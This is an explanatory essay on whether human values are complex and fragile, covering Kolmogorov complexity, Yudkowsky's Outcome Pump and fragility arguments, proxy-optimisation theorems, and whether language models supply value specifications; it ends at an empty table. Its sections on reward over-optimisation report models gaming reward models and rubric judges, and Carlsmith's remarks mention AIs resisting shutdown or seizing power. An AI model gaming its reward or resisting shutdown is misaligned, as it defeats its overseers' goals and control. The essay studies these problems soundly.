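# Description length and the claim that human values are complex

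## What does it mean to say that human values take many bits to describe?

Complexity of value is the claim that no short description picks out what humans want. It comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for it since 2007. If the claim is right, nobody can specify a good goal for a very powerful machine in one sentence or one page of code, because either would leave out too much. Critics now answer that AI models trained on human text already contain most of what would be left out.

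"Values" here covers more than morals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines them as systematic preferences, the criteria by which people rate some options above others. "Short" has a technical meaning from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s.

### Bits and shortest programs

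A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the possibilities. Six answers single out one square of a chessboard, since 2^6 = 64, and n answers single out one thing among 2^n. The description length of a thing is the number of bits in a message that picks it out for a given reader. The definition has to specify the reader because a message like "the usual place" may tell an old friend where to go but wouldn't help anyone else.

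The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed general-purpose computer and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s. A program can print it with a one-line loop and the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The digits of pi look random but also come from a short program. In contrast, almost certainly no program for a list of ten thousand coin tosses is much shorter than the list itself.

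Conditional complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, asks the reader to imagine sending x to a friend who already knows a similar string y. Suppose x is the list of ten thousand tosses, and the friend has a copy with one toss wrong. K(x) is about 10,000 bits, but K(x | y) is about 14 bits to identify the wrong toss, plus a small fixed instruction to correct it.

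One way to describe x is to describe y and then say how to get from y to x. So K(x) is at most about K(y) + K(x | y), with a small extra term to mark where one message ends and the next begins. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates this bound with a trained AI model in place of y. If y is already given, the remaining message can be very short, but its length doesn't include the bits needed to describe y.

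K(x) depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most the length of a translator, whatever x is. For example, the shortest Java program for x can run on a LISP machine with a translator in front, and the reverse also works. This constant stops mattering as strings get ever longer, but it may matter a great deal for a single fixed object such as human values. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that the constant can in practice be arbitrarily large, and Grünwald and Vitányi call a bare statement of the form K(a) = b "not very meaningful" for this reason. Human values would take only a handful of bits in a language with a built-in command for "whatever people would want". The claim that they are complex is therefore only meaningful for a language with no built-in knowledge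 of people.

No program can compute K either. If one could, a short search program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a given number m. The search program and m together take about 2 log m bits plus a constant, which is less than m when m is large. That string would then have a description shorter than its shortest description, which is impossible.

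Upper bounds on complexity are easy to find, because the length of any description is one, and an ordinary file compressor will often produce a fairly short description. Lower bounds are much harder. Shen proves that every sound formal theory has a limit such that no statement of the form "the complexity of x exceeds n" has a proof when n is above it. For the usual theories, Shen puts this limit, very roughly, at no more than 100,000 bits. The results of a million coin tosses are almost certainly more complex than that, yet no one can prove this in standard mathematics. So we probably can't prove that human values are complex the way we prove that a number is prime. The case has to rest on the failure of the short descriptions people have tried, and on reasons to expect other short descriptions to fail too.

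Grünwald and Vitányi extend the definition of complexity from strings to functions. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, to any precision, on any input. If we treat human values as a function from outcomes to ratings, their complexity is the length of the shortest program that rates every outcome as people would. The mathematics does not determine which people's ratings to use, or how much those people should reflect first.

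### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a parable, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, published on 24 November 2007. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump in your pocket, a device containing a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. If you set it to reset unless a coin lands heads, and then toss the coin, you will see heads. You can also set different chances of a reset for different outcomes, so that the device favours outcomes with more of something.

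The pump has no mind and can't take instructions in English, but it does have scanners and pattern matching. You hold up a photograph of your mother, have the pump pick out her whole body, and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky, far enough from the centre to make a reset very unlikely. The pump also has an emergency button for regret and avoids futures in which you press it, but a burning beam kills you before you can.

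Yudkowsky then tries to patch the wish. If it forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Each clause added to the wish records another judgment that a human rescuer would have made without thinking, such as not blowing up the building. The user also wanted more than to get her away from the building, or even to keep her alive. It matters whether she is burned or traumatised, and whether the family dog dies fetching help. It would matter a little if saving her destroyed every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor. Yudkowsky grants that all these judgments together have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, but denies that it is therefore small, and concludes: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky said that the essay is about how much a system would have to value, not what an AI could understand.

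The story illustrates how a proxy can fail when something searches every physically possible path for a high score. But the number of paths is not evidence that values need a long description. Chess has more positions than anyone could list, yet the rule for what counts as a win fits in a sentence or two. The same problem affects Heylighen's argument that a complete mathematical measure of value is impossible because interacting variables produce more outcomes than any computer could evaluate. That argument concerns computing time, not description length, since a ten-line program can define ratings for more cases than any machine will ever work through. To show that values take many bits to describe, the story needs the further premise that no such compact rule underlies the judgments about the burns, the dog and the fugue.

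In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) test compact rules proposed by moral philosophers. They imagine an unstoppably powerful and perfectly literal Golem Genie that will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each looping through its best moment. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy desires, it may find it easier to rewire people so that they desire only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm call these cases intuition pumps, and the cases do depend on the reader recoiling from each result. They are still better evidence than the burning building, because the rules they test come from people who spent careers on the problem. Muehlhauser and Helm do not give up on compact statements altogether, and end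 by recommending theories based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions. These theories describe values by referring to the people who hold them.

### The thesis and its counting argument

*Complexity of value*, a reference article by Yudkowsky last updated in April 2016, gives the fullest statement of the thesis. The thesis applies only to a system that must be complete when its makers finish it, with no further observation of humans. Yudkowsky argues that what people want is intrinsically complex, meaning that it consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He also argues that it is incompressible, meaning that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction happens to produce good outcomes either. A further proposition, fragility, concerns what happens when part of the description is missing.

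Yudkowsky illustrates intrinsic complexity with an attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards. After correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The teacher has to add that beliefs should be true and friends real, and then explain what makes a friendship good, because none of these answers follows from the earlier ones.

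To suggest how many such facts there might be, Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, health, freedom, fairness in who gets what, adventure, a good reputation, and many other things. One can try to shorten it by saying that people want freedom because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky tests this by looking for something else that would produce more happiness than freedom does. A weak happiness-maximiser might give people a little more freedom, but a very powerful one could produce more happiness by setting a great many brains to maximum happiness, and would have no need to give people freedom. If that outcome seems to lack something, then people don't value freedom only for the happiness it brings.

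*Thou Art Godshatter*, a post by Yudkowsky from earlier in November 2007, gives an evolutionary explanation for why people ended up with such a list. Natural selection has a single criterion, reproductive success, but the animals it shaped before humans appeared could not reason about reproduction. They could not foresee that fat eaten in autumn would mean offspring in spring, so selection made fat taste good. It added such rewards one at a time, for food, sex, status, siblings, and discovery. Evolution cannot discard an old design and start afresh, so when brains capable of planning appeared, they planned how to get the rewards already in place. The single criterion became "a thousand shards of desire". Heylighen gives much the same account in academic terms, in which natural selection added one internal stand-in for fitness after another, at different levels and time scales, and never combined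 them into one score.

Yudkowsky contrasts human values with truth-finding, which seems to have a simple core of preferring simpler hypotheses and updating them on the evidence. Training on a few kinds of factual problem can therefore carry over to a very different kind. Human brains, for example, were selected to find fruit and spot conspirators, and they later discovered general relativity. If values have no such core, training on a few kinds of moral problem gives no comparable assurance of success on a new kind. Yudkowsky admits that one cannot settle the question before settling what makes a value judgment correct, so the contrast is a conjecture, though one with strong intuitive support.

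In support of incompressibility the article also offers an argument from counting. Most strings of 1,000 bytes, Yudkowsky writes, have no short description however clever one is, and fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true figure is far more lopsided. A string of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 of them. Descriptions of at most 990 bytes have at most 7,920 bits, and there are fewer than 2^7921 of those. Since each description picks out at most one string, fewer than one string in 2^79 is compressible that far, and 2^79 is about 600 billion trillion. (The figure of 1 in 1,024 is the bound for saving more than ten bits. Ten bytes are eighty.)

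The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to strings chosen at random. Nearly all strings of a million letters are gibberish, but that is no evidence about whether a particular file is a novel. The files on an ordinary computer compress very well because something with structure produced them. Applying the arithmetic to human values requires assuming that they resemble a random draw in the relevant respect, which is most of what was in dispute.

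Defenders reply that very few of the goals a mind could have are simple, so whoever claims that human values are simple owes the evidence. They add that the human brain holds an enormous amount of data, assembled by accident, and that it would be odd if all of it summed to one neat principle. This second argument is better, but it depends on the history of the brain, and counting possible goals adds little to it. Sceptics can also ask how much of the data belongs to values at all. Grünwald and Vitányi distinguish the meaningful information in an object from the accidental. A record of planetary positions, for example, divides into the laws of gravity, which are short, and the measurement errors, which may not be. Some of the detail in a brain is surely like the errors. How easily a person gets hooked on gambling is a fact about that person's motivation, and one that he or she might gladly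 discard on reflection. The defender needs a large share of the detail to survive such reflection. Frankena's list is some evidence that it does, since people who think hard about freedom or friendship rarely decide to drop them.

### Estimates of the size

In a 2024 reply to critics, Yudkowsky guessed that human values take a few tens of thousands of bits to describe, said that anything over a hundred and under a billion would pose about the same problem, and used 13,333 as a placeholder. That many bits would fit in about 1,700 characters of plain text. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a person could enter them by answering 13,333 yes-or-no questions, since the point was how much information has to get into a system's preferences, not how hard it is to put there. Yudkowsky gives no derivation for the figures, and the range spans seven orders of magnitude.

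Another guess comes from work on formal specifications. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) reports a conjecture that many everyday tasks, like drafting emails or translating, would take at least a million lines of code to specify. At thirty characters a line, a million lines is about 240 million bits before compression, which is near the top of Yudkowsky's range.

The genome gives a firmer upper bound, though only for the innate part of human values. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits because it is one of four letters. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, for the whole human body. Yudkowsky tried to tighten this bound. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, from 4 November 2007, starts from the estimate that selection among mammals supplies about one bit per generation, while copying errors strike about one base in a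 hundred million. Selection could then protect only about a hundred million bases from decay, and everything meaningful in the genome would fit in 25 megabytes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the argument confused two senses of information. He accepted the limit of about one bit per generation, in the sense of halving the possibilities, but denied that it limited the length of the meaningful DNA. Yudkowsky's simulation then failed to reproduce the result, and a rewritten version suggested that the whole genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the post withdrawing the calculation. That leaves the bound at 6.2 billion bits, about six times the billion bits at the top of the 2024 range.

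Even the genome's 775 megabytes is not an upper bound on the information needed to describe an adult's values. As Heylighen notes, people add learned associations, beliefs and social norms to their innate mechanisms, and DNA does not encode these additions. A taste for Bach, for example, depends on hearing his music. The genome also produces a person only through a living human egg cell in a womb, so a bare computer would need a description of the cell and the womb as well. In the notation above, 775 megabytes is therefore closer to a bound on K(x | y) than on K(x).

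### Could there be a simple core after all?

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. His evidence is that people predict the values of strangers well. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this from the cousin's wish to stay healthy and common knowledge about scorpions, without learning it as a separate fact.

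De Font-Reaulx writes the idea as a formula. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x_i)

where r(o) is the worth of o for its own sake, and each Impact term is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some other outcome x_i. Take a flu vaccination, which nobody enjoys, so that r is zero. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 and avoiding it 0, and the vaccine cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 4. The expected value rises from −10 to −4, and the vaccination is worth +6. A person with a few basic values and a good picture of the world can generate ratings for any number of outcomes this way, including catastrophes that have never happened.

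This seriously weakens one argument for the thesis, which lists the many things people care about and counts each as additional bits. The value of fast cars and national holidays may well derive from something else. So do most of the special cases in the Outcome Pump's wish: the explosion and the broken neck are both bad because the mother dies. The thesis itself is weakened less, because the formula still contains r, which someone has to specify, and de Font-Reaulx does not offer a short r (he mentions pleasure and pain as a candidate but calls it empirically implausible). Frankena listed things people value for their own sake, so the items on his list are candidates for r. The instrumental reasoning also uses a picture of the world, which a machine starting from nothing would have to acquire first, though those bits count as knowledge and not as values.

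The other objection comes from Yudkowsky's own article, and it may succeed in strictly mathematical terms. The definition of K puts no limit on how long a program runs. Evolution is a simple process, and its products are intricate mainly because it ran for so long. A tiny program might re-run evolution, produce and discard a hundred billion intelligent species, and stop at one whose values resemble ours. Yudkowsky suggests that a Turing machine (a simple model of a general computer) with perhaps 100 states could do this. Such a machine takes under 2,000 bits to write down if its tape uses two symbols. If it exists, the Kolmogorov complexity of something close to human values is far below 13,333 bits.

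Yudkowsky concedes the possibility but sets it aside because the program would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and destroy vast numbers of thinking beings. The final wording of the thesis allows for such a program, since it claims only that developers have no viable and acceptable way, which they could reliably know to be right, to write down good preferences in a small amount of code. This is easier to defend than a claim about K, but it may not stay true, because what developers can find and have the computing power to run changes with their tools.

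## How much is lost when a few of the bits are missing?

Yudkowsky argues that a nearly complete description of human values would not be nearly as good as a complete one, which makes the description's length a bigger problem. In his January 2009 post *Value is Fragile*, he claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and from the standards by which people revise their morals. He would welcome an unfamiliar future, such as a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand, but thinks that even this would come about only if something with roughly human standards worked towards it.

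Yudkowsky's post describes minds that have almost all of human values but lack one part. A mind without boredom finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. A mind that values enjoyable feelings, but not their connection to anything real, feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this last case is possible. He thinks that more than one omission would ruin the future by itself, but not that every omission would.

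Yudkowsky later illustrated the idea with hypothetical figures in *Complexity of value*. If an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with only 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, uses the analogy of a telephone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

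But that is because phone companies assign numbers without regard to who resembles whom. A letter with a slightly wrong house number, by contrast, goes to a neighbour. We can't tell from the number of bytes in a description of values whether it is more like a phone number or a street address. One wrong bit in a compressed file may garble everything after it, while one wrong bit in an uncompressed photograph changes a single dot.

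### Would any capable agent get bored?

One objection to the first case is that boredom is useful. Any agent has to divide its effort between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one, and an agent that never looks will do badly. A capable AI should therefore develop something like boredom on its own, and its designers could safely leave out the bits that specify it.

Yudkowsky had answered this eleven days earlier in *In Praise of Boredom*. A machine whose only goal is making paperclips would spend some resources looking for better ways to make them. Each further improvement would be worth less, so it would search less and less and repeat the best known method forever. Human boredom does not fade like that, because people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, and novelty of a particular kind. They tire of playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers, even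 if the pixels change colour, but not of breathing or thinking.

This seems right about the machine, since an agent that explores only because exploring is useful will stop when it is no longer useful. It is less clearly right about people. Commenters on the post pointed out that some players enjoy Mario Kart thousands of times, and that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way for years. But even they would probably object to repeating one identical moment forever, and that objection is enough for the fragility argument.

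### Missing parts and inaccurate parts

All of Yudkowsky's cases remove a component completely. An AI could instead have every component but get each slightly wrong, which may do far less damage. Suppose a system has 100 units of resources to split between two goods, x and y, and the true value of a split is √(xy). The best split is 50 each, which is worth 50. A system that values only x puts everything into x, which is worth √(100 × 0) = 0. A system that values both goods but weights them 60 to 40, by maximising x^0.6 × y^0.4, puts 60 into x and 40 into y, which is worth √2400, or about 49.

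Whether ignoring y loses all the value depends on the formula for true value. Under √(xy), no amount of x makes up for having no y. If true value is instead √x + √y, each good is worth something alone. The best split is still 50 each, now worth about 14.1, and ignoring y gives √100 = 10, or 71 per cent of the best. An omission is therefore disastrous only if the other goods can't substitute for the missing one. Consciousness may well be like a factor in the product, since many people would say that nothing else counts without it. Other items on Frankena's list look more like terms in the sum, since a world without adventure could still have friendship and knowledge.

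Small errors can also be harmful. A system could give the goods the same 60–40 weights but add them, maximising 0.6x + 0.4y. A unit of x then adds more to the score than a unit of y, so the system puts all 100 units into x and the true value, √(xy), is again 0. This proxy includes both goods and weights them reasonably, but it combines them in the wrong way.

If a proxy's rating of every possible outcome is within ε of the true rating, the outcome it rates highest is guaranteed to be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overrate the first and underrate the second by at most ε each. This is a strict condition, and the weighted sum fails it badly, since it rates the 100–0 split at 60 when the true value is 0. *On the fragility of values* reaches a similar conclusion about a machine that maximises the right utility function plus a wrong one, if the wrong one makes little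 difference to the total. On this view, values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in a utility function, and the fragility lies in defining them.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled a person who cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot raises the proxy's value as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further, spend the freed resources on one that the proxy includes, and score higher.

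The lowest possible value may be tolerable, but the main theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then, whatever level of utility one names, the robot ends up below it, no matter which attributes the proxy leaves out, as long as it leaves out at least one.

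The second condition matters a great deal. In the example with √x + √y, the loss stopped at 29 per cent because y could not fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation system. Value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement raises them to about 7.1 each. If the other two stop at zero, the total is 14.1, again 71 per cent of the best. If community well-being had no lower limit, the loss could be far larger.

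Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how an incomplete proxy can be safe. If the robot has to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, any gain in score on a suitable proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy so that it includes whatever matters most at the time. Updating works only while the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not interfere with the updates. The bad result thus depends on the proxy staying fixed.

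### What happens when training pursues a learned reward too far

Developers face a milder version of this problem when they train language models. The reward often comes from a second model, called a reward model, which is a proxy trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually make results worse, as scored by a stronger reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their finding.

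Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern when the reward came from a list of written criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions while a weaker AI judge checked each answer against the criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one not used in training both graded the model on a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then began to fall, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 per cent at step 600.

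Yang and colleagues attribute the divergence to easy ways of satisfying the criteria. For example, a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary will satisfy "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. The stronger judge can err, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other rose. The losses were about a tenth of the peak in medicine (averaged over the last 200 steps) and a third in science, far from the total loss in Yudkowsky's cases. But 600 steps of training on a small model is weak optimisation compared with what Yudkowsky has in mind, so these runs can't show where the decline would end.

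Not every flawed proxy leads to a decline, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking of answers, so selecting hard for a high score does no harm. Errors do damage when they favour the outputs that optimisation is already pushing towards.

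### Do learned faces lack nostrils?

Katja Grace, who studies the likely course of AI, doubts that learned values would have gaps like those in Yudkowsky's cases. Someone describing a face from scratch might forget to mention nostrils, but a model that has learned from many photographs includes them. Most of its faces look like faces, even though it has learned imperfectly what a face looks like. Grace compares forgetting that consciousness is good to forgetting nostrils. A system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples would probably get much closer than a hand-written definition. In terms of the two goods, Grace expects errors like the 60–40 split rather than the missing y.

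Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that one should ask such a system for the most face-like thing possible. A face generator produces typical faces, but an AI pursuing good outcomes looks for the one that its own scoring rates highest, which is a much harder test of the scoring. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, they often get noise and dense patterns that don't look like anything to a person. The best possible future according to a learned score might be just as unrecognisable.

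Defenders of Grace's analogy reply that modern image generators combine a model of which images are realistic with a preference for faces, rather than simply maximising a score for faces, and that an AI could choose plans in a similar way. This would probably help, but a planner that stays close to familiar plans will also miss good futures that look unfamiliar.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a different objection. He argues that calling a description "slightly wrong" presupposes a measure of distance between descriptions, and nobody has defined the relevant one. Two descriptions of value that are close together in a machine's representation may be disastrously different to a person. In the two-goods example, x^0.6 × y^0.4 and 0.6x + 0.4y look alike on paper but yield 49 and 0. Defining closeness as agreement within ε on every outcome would be safe, but nobody can check this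 for outcomes that have never occurred. Critics respond that machine learning is good at learning human notions of similarity from data. Wentworth accepts this for concepts like "tree" but not for values, partly because people disagree even about what values are.

Grace also argues that a small error is fatal only if an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values permanently. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can keep modifying them, the outcome depends on whether correction keeps pace with that influence. Corporations and political processes already pursue goals that differ from broad human values, and law and social pressure partly restrain them. The result about updating the proxy supports Grace's argument, but only under that result's conditions on speed and interference. Correction may also have limits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports, citing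 Gao's work, that retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

### How hard the system optimises

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks that people in this debate often disagree because they are imagining different systems. Turner measures fragility by how much worse the outcome becomes, by human standards, if a system's goals change a little and everything else stays the same. This depends on how hard the system optimises.

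The two goods also illustrate this. Suppose the true value is √(xy) and a system ignores y. If it takes as much x as possible, it achieves 0. If it instead picks at random from the 1 per cent of splits with the most x, it achieves about 7 on average. Picking at random from the half with the most x raises the average to about 39, although the system's values are equally incomplete in all three cases.

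In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined value fragility as the claim that a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will by default be low in value for another agent whose values, after reflection, are slightly different. The definition covers any two agents, including two people. Carlsmith warns against relying on the example of paperclips, because the definition concerns slight differences and a desire for paperclips is very different from human values. An AI with a somewhat odd idea of helpfulness might behave much like a properly helpful one until it optimised very hard.

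In a later essay on how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe, Carlsmith accepts that value is fragile when an AI wants particular long-term outcomes and pursues them extremely hard. Unless such an AI gives real weight to exactly the right values, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But Carlsmith thinks developers should avoid building such AIs and aim instead for ones that follow instructions safely. For these AIs, the most important motives are aversions to certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or taking power. The aversions need not use human concepts, as long as the AI behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they fail on some trick images that would not fool a person.

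This approach requires much less to be exactly right, but Carlsmith does not claim that it is safe. An AI with some long-term aims might find a harmful plan that its aversions don't cover, and the stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict its behavior in new situations. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down opportunities for power.

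## Have pretrained language models made the description short?

Even before language models, some people hoped that a machine could learn what people value, so that nobody would have to write it all down. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws for intelligent machines because laws are ambiguous and a very clever machine would search them for loopholes. He proposed instead to train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness rewarded them.

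In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the machine would be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky said that the problem was general to learning from labelled examples. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem, only primitive systems that fail trivially.

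Yudkowsky tried to supply the general argument in 2008. He wrote that a machine can easily tell the two kinds of face apart, but it also has to decide which differences matter. A molecular smiley and the smile of someone with a badly burned face both differ from an ordinary smile, but only the second should count as a smile. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of examples fits an enormous number of these sortings, including some that count the molecular smiley as a smile. New cases can also raise considerations that never affected the old labels. For example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder.

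This count has the same weakness as the one about random strings. It treats every way of sorting the images alike, but any learner favours some ways over others. Yudkowsky said that the outcome depends on how the learner generalises, and only experience could show whether neural networks generalise roughly as people do. On ordinary concepts, the networks have done much better than he suggested. He ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by training a network on won and lost games, but networks trained on records of games have since learned to play chess. It now looks as though Hibbard was right to predict, in an email of June 2006, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people.

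Better recognition does not answer Yudkowsky's other objection, that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. By 2004 Hibbard had revised the plan so that people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's concept of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then mass-produce whatever most resembled people agreeing.

### The case that models supply the missing bits

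In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was close to solving value specification. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and Barnett judged its answers nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. It can therefore serve as a function from described outcomes to ratings, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected such a function to be hard to produce. Barnett was claiming more than that GPT-4 understands human values, since a system could understand them and still lie or stay silent. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that models would soon match people at judging outcomes.

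Barnett takes complexity of value to show only that a system has to learn human values, because nobody can write them out by hand. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them, and Yudkowsky replied that making a system care was always the hard part. Others say that a superintelligence would need a better judge than an average person. Barnett thinks this is inconsistent with the story of the Outcome Pump, where the wish leaves out judgments that the user's own brain would have made. He seems right about the burning building, since any current model would object to a plan that blows it up. But the model can only judge what the description of the plan mentions. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* makes this point about plans from superhuman systems, arguing that working out all the consequences takes intelligence as well as knowledge of what people would say about those consequences.

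That post is a reply to *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They argue that values cannot be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them, and children must be able to learn them within a few years. Science, unlike values, can grow without limit because specialists can divide it up. They add that language models can already give good moral evaluations of complex actions that a superintelligence might take.

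The argument from children puts a limit on K(values | a child's brain), which may be much smaller than K(values). Human children are born disposed to want many of the things their parents want. An alien child disposed to sort pebbles might learn our language from the same upbringing and still want to sort pebbles. Values that a child can learn in a few years could also have a long description. A child who hears ten million words a year has heard about 250 million characters of speech by age five. At one bit per character, that is 250 million bits, and a good part of them could be information about values.

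Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, guesses that the innate drives behind compassion would fit in a few hundred lines of pseudocode, but points out that nobody knows what they are. He also denies that developers are approximating these drives when they train a reward model on human ratings. The ratings come from adults, and an adult's sense of humour, for example, is very different from the innate mechanism that makes people laugh. So even if the drives are simple, that is no reason to trust the reward model.

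Language models don't grow up as children do, so optimists need another reason to expect them to contain a usable concept of human values. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asks whether a powerful learner that only predicts data would acquire one. His answer depends on the idea that some concepts are natural, meaning that any system must use them to predict the world without simulating every detail. "Tree" is probably one. Human values might be another, because anyone predicting what people will do needs some idea of what they want.

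Wentworth gave this about a 70 per cent chance, though he later explained that the figure covered the things people care about and that he was less sure about values themselves. He put the chance that later training would then use the concept at only 10 to 20 per cent. The second figure is lower because pointers to related concepts are just as short as the pointer to the right one. To a model that knows the world well, "the person is happy" and "the person pressed the approval button" may be equally simple. If the two always went together in training, the data would not favour either. Hibbard's machine would face the same ambiguity today, with the button in place of the smiley.

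### Large alone, small given the model

Conditional complexity makes the optimists' claim precise. K(values) may be large while K(values | model) is small, because the model already contains most of the bits. Yudkowsky wrote that Frankena's list does not fit in one page of Python code, which can be true even if the list fits easily in a page that starts by loading a language model. Yudkowsky's side can accept this, and according to *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* nobody ever disputed that an AI would be able to work out what humans want. Barnett quotes an article from Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found. According to the article, a function for inferring human values from evidence might be much simpler than the values themselves, but as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had failed.

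The length of the remaining description can be measured, at least for some tasks. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* defines a task as a set of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a score for each answer. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, written C(T_δ), is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. For example, a program that solves 90 per cent of school mathematics problems without a model needs instructions for understanding English, planning a solution and calculating, whereas one that can use a model may need little more than a prompt.

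Like K, these quantities are uncomputable, so the researchers built programs and counted their bits to get upper bounds. The programs contained compressed prompts, compressed training examples, or adjustments to the model's weights. The count includes the script and its data, but not standard Python libraries or the work of finding the program. The researchers tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion) on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following explicit instructions.

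| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
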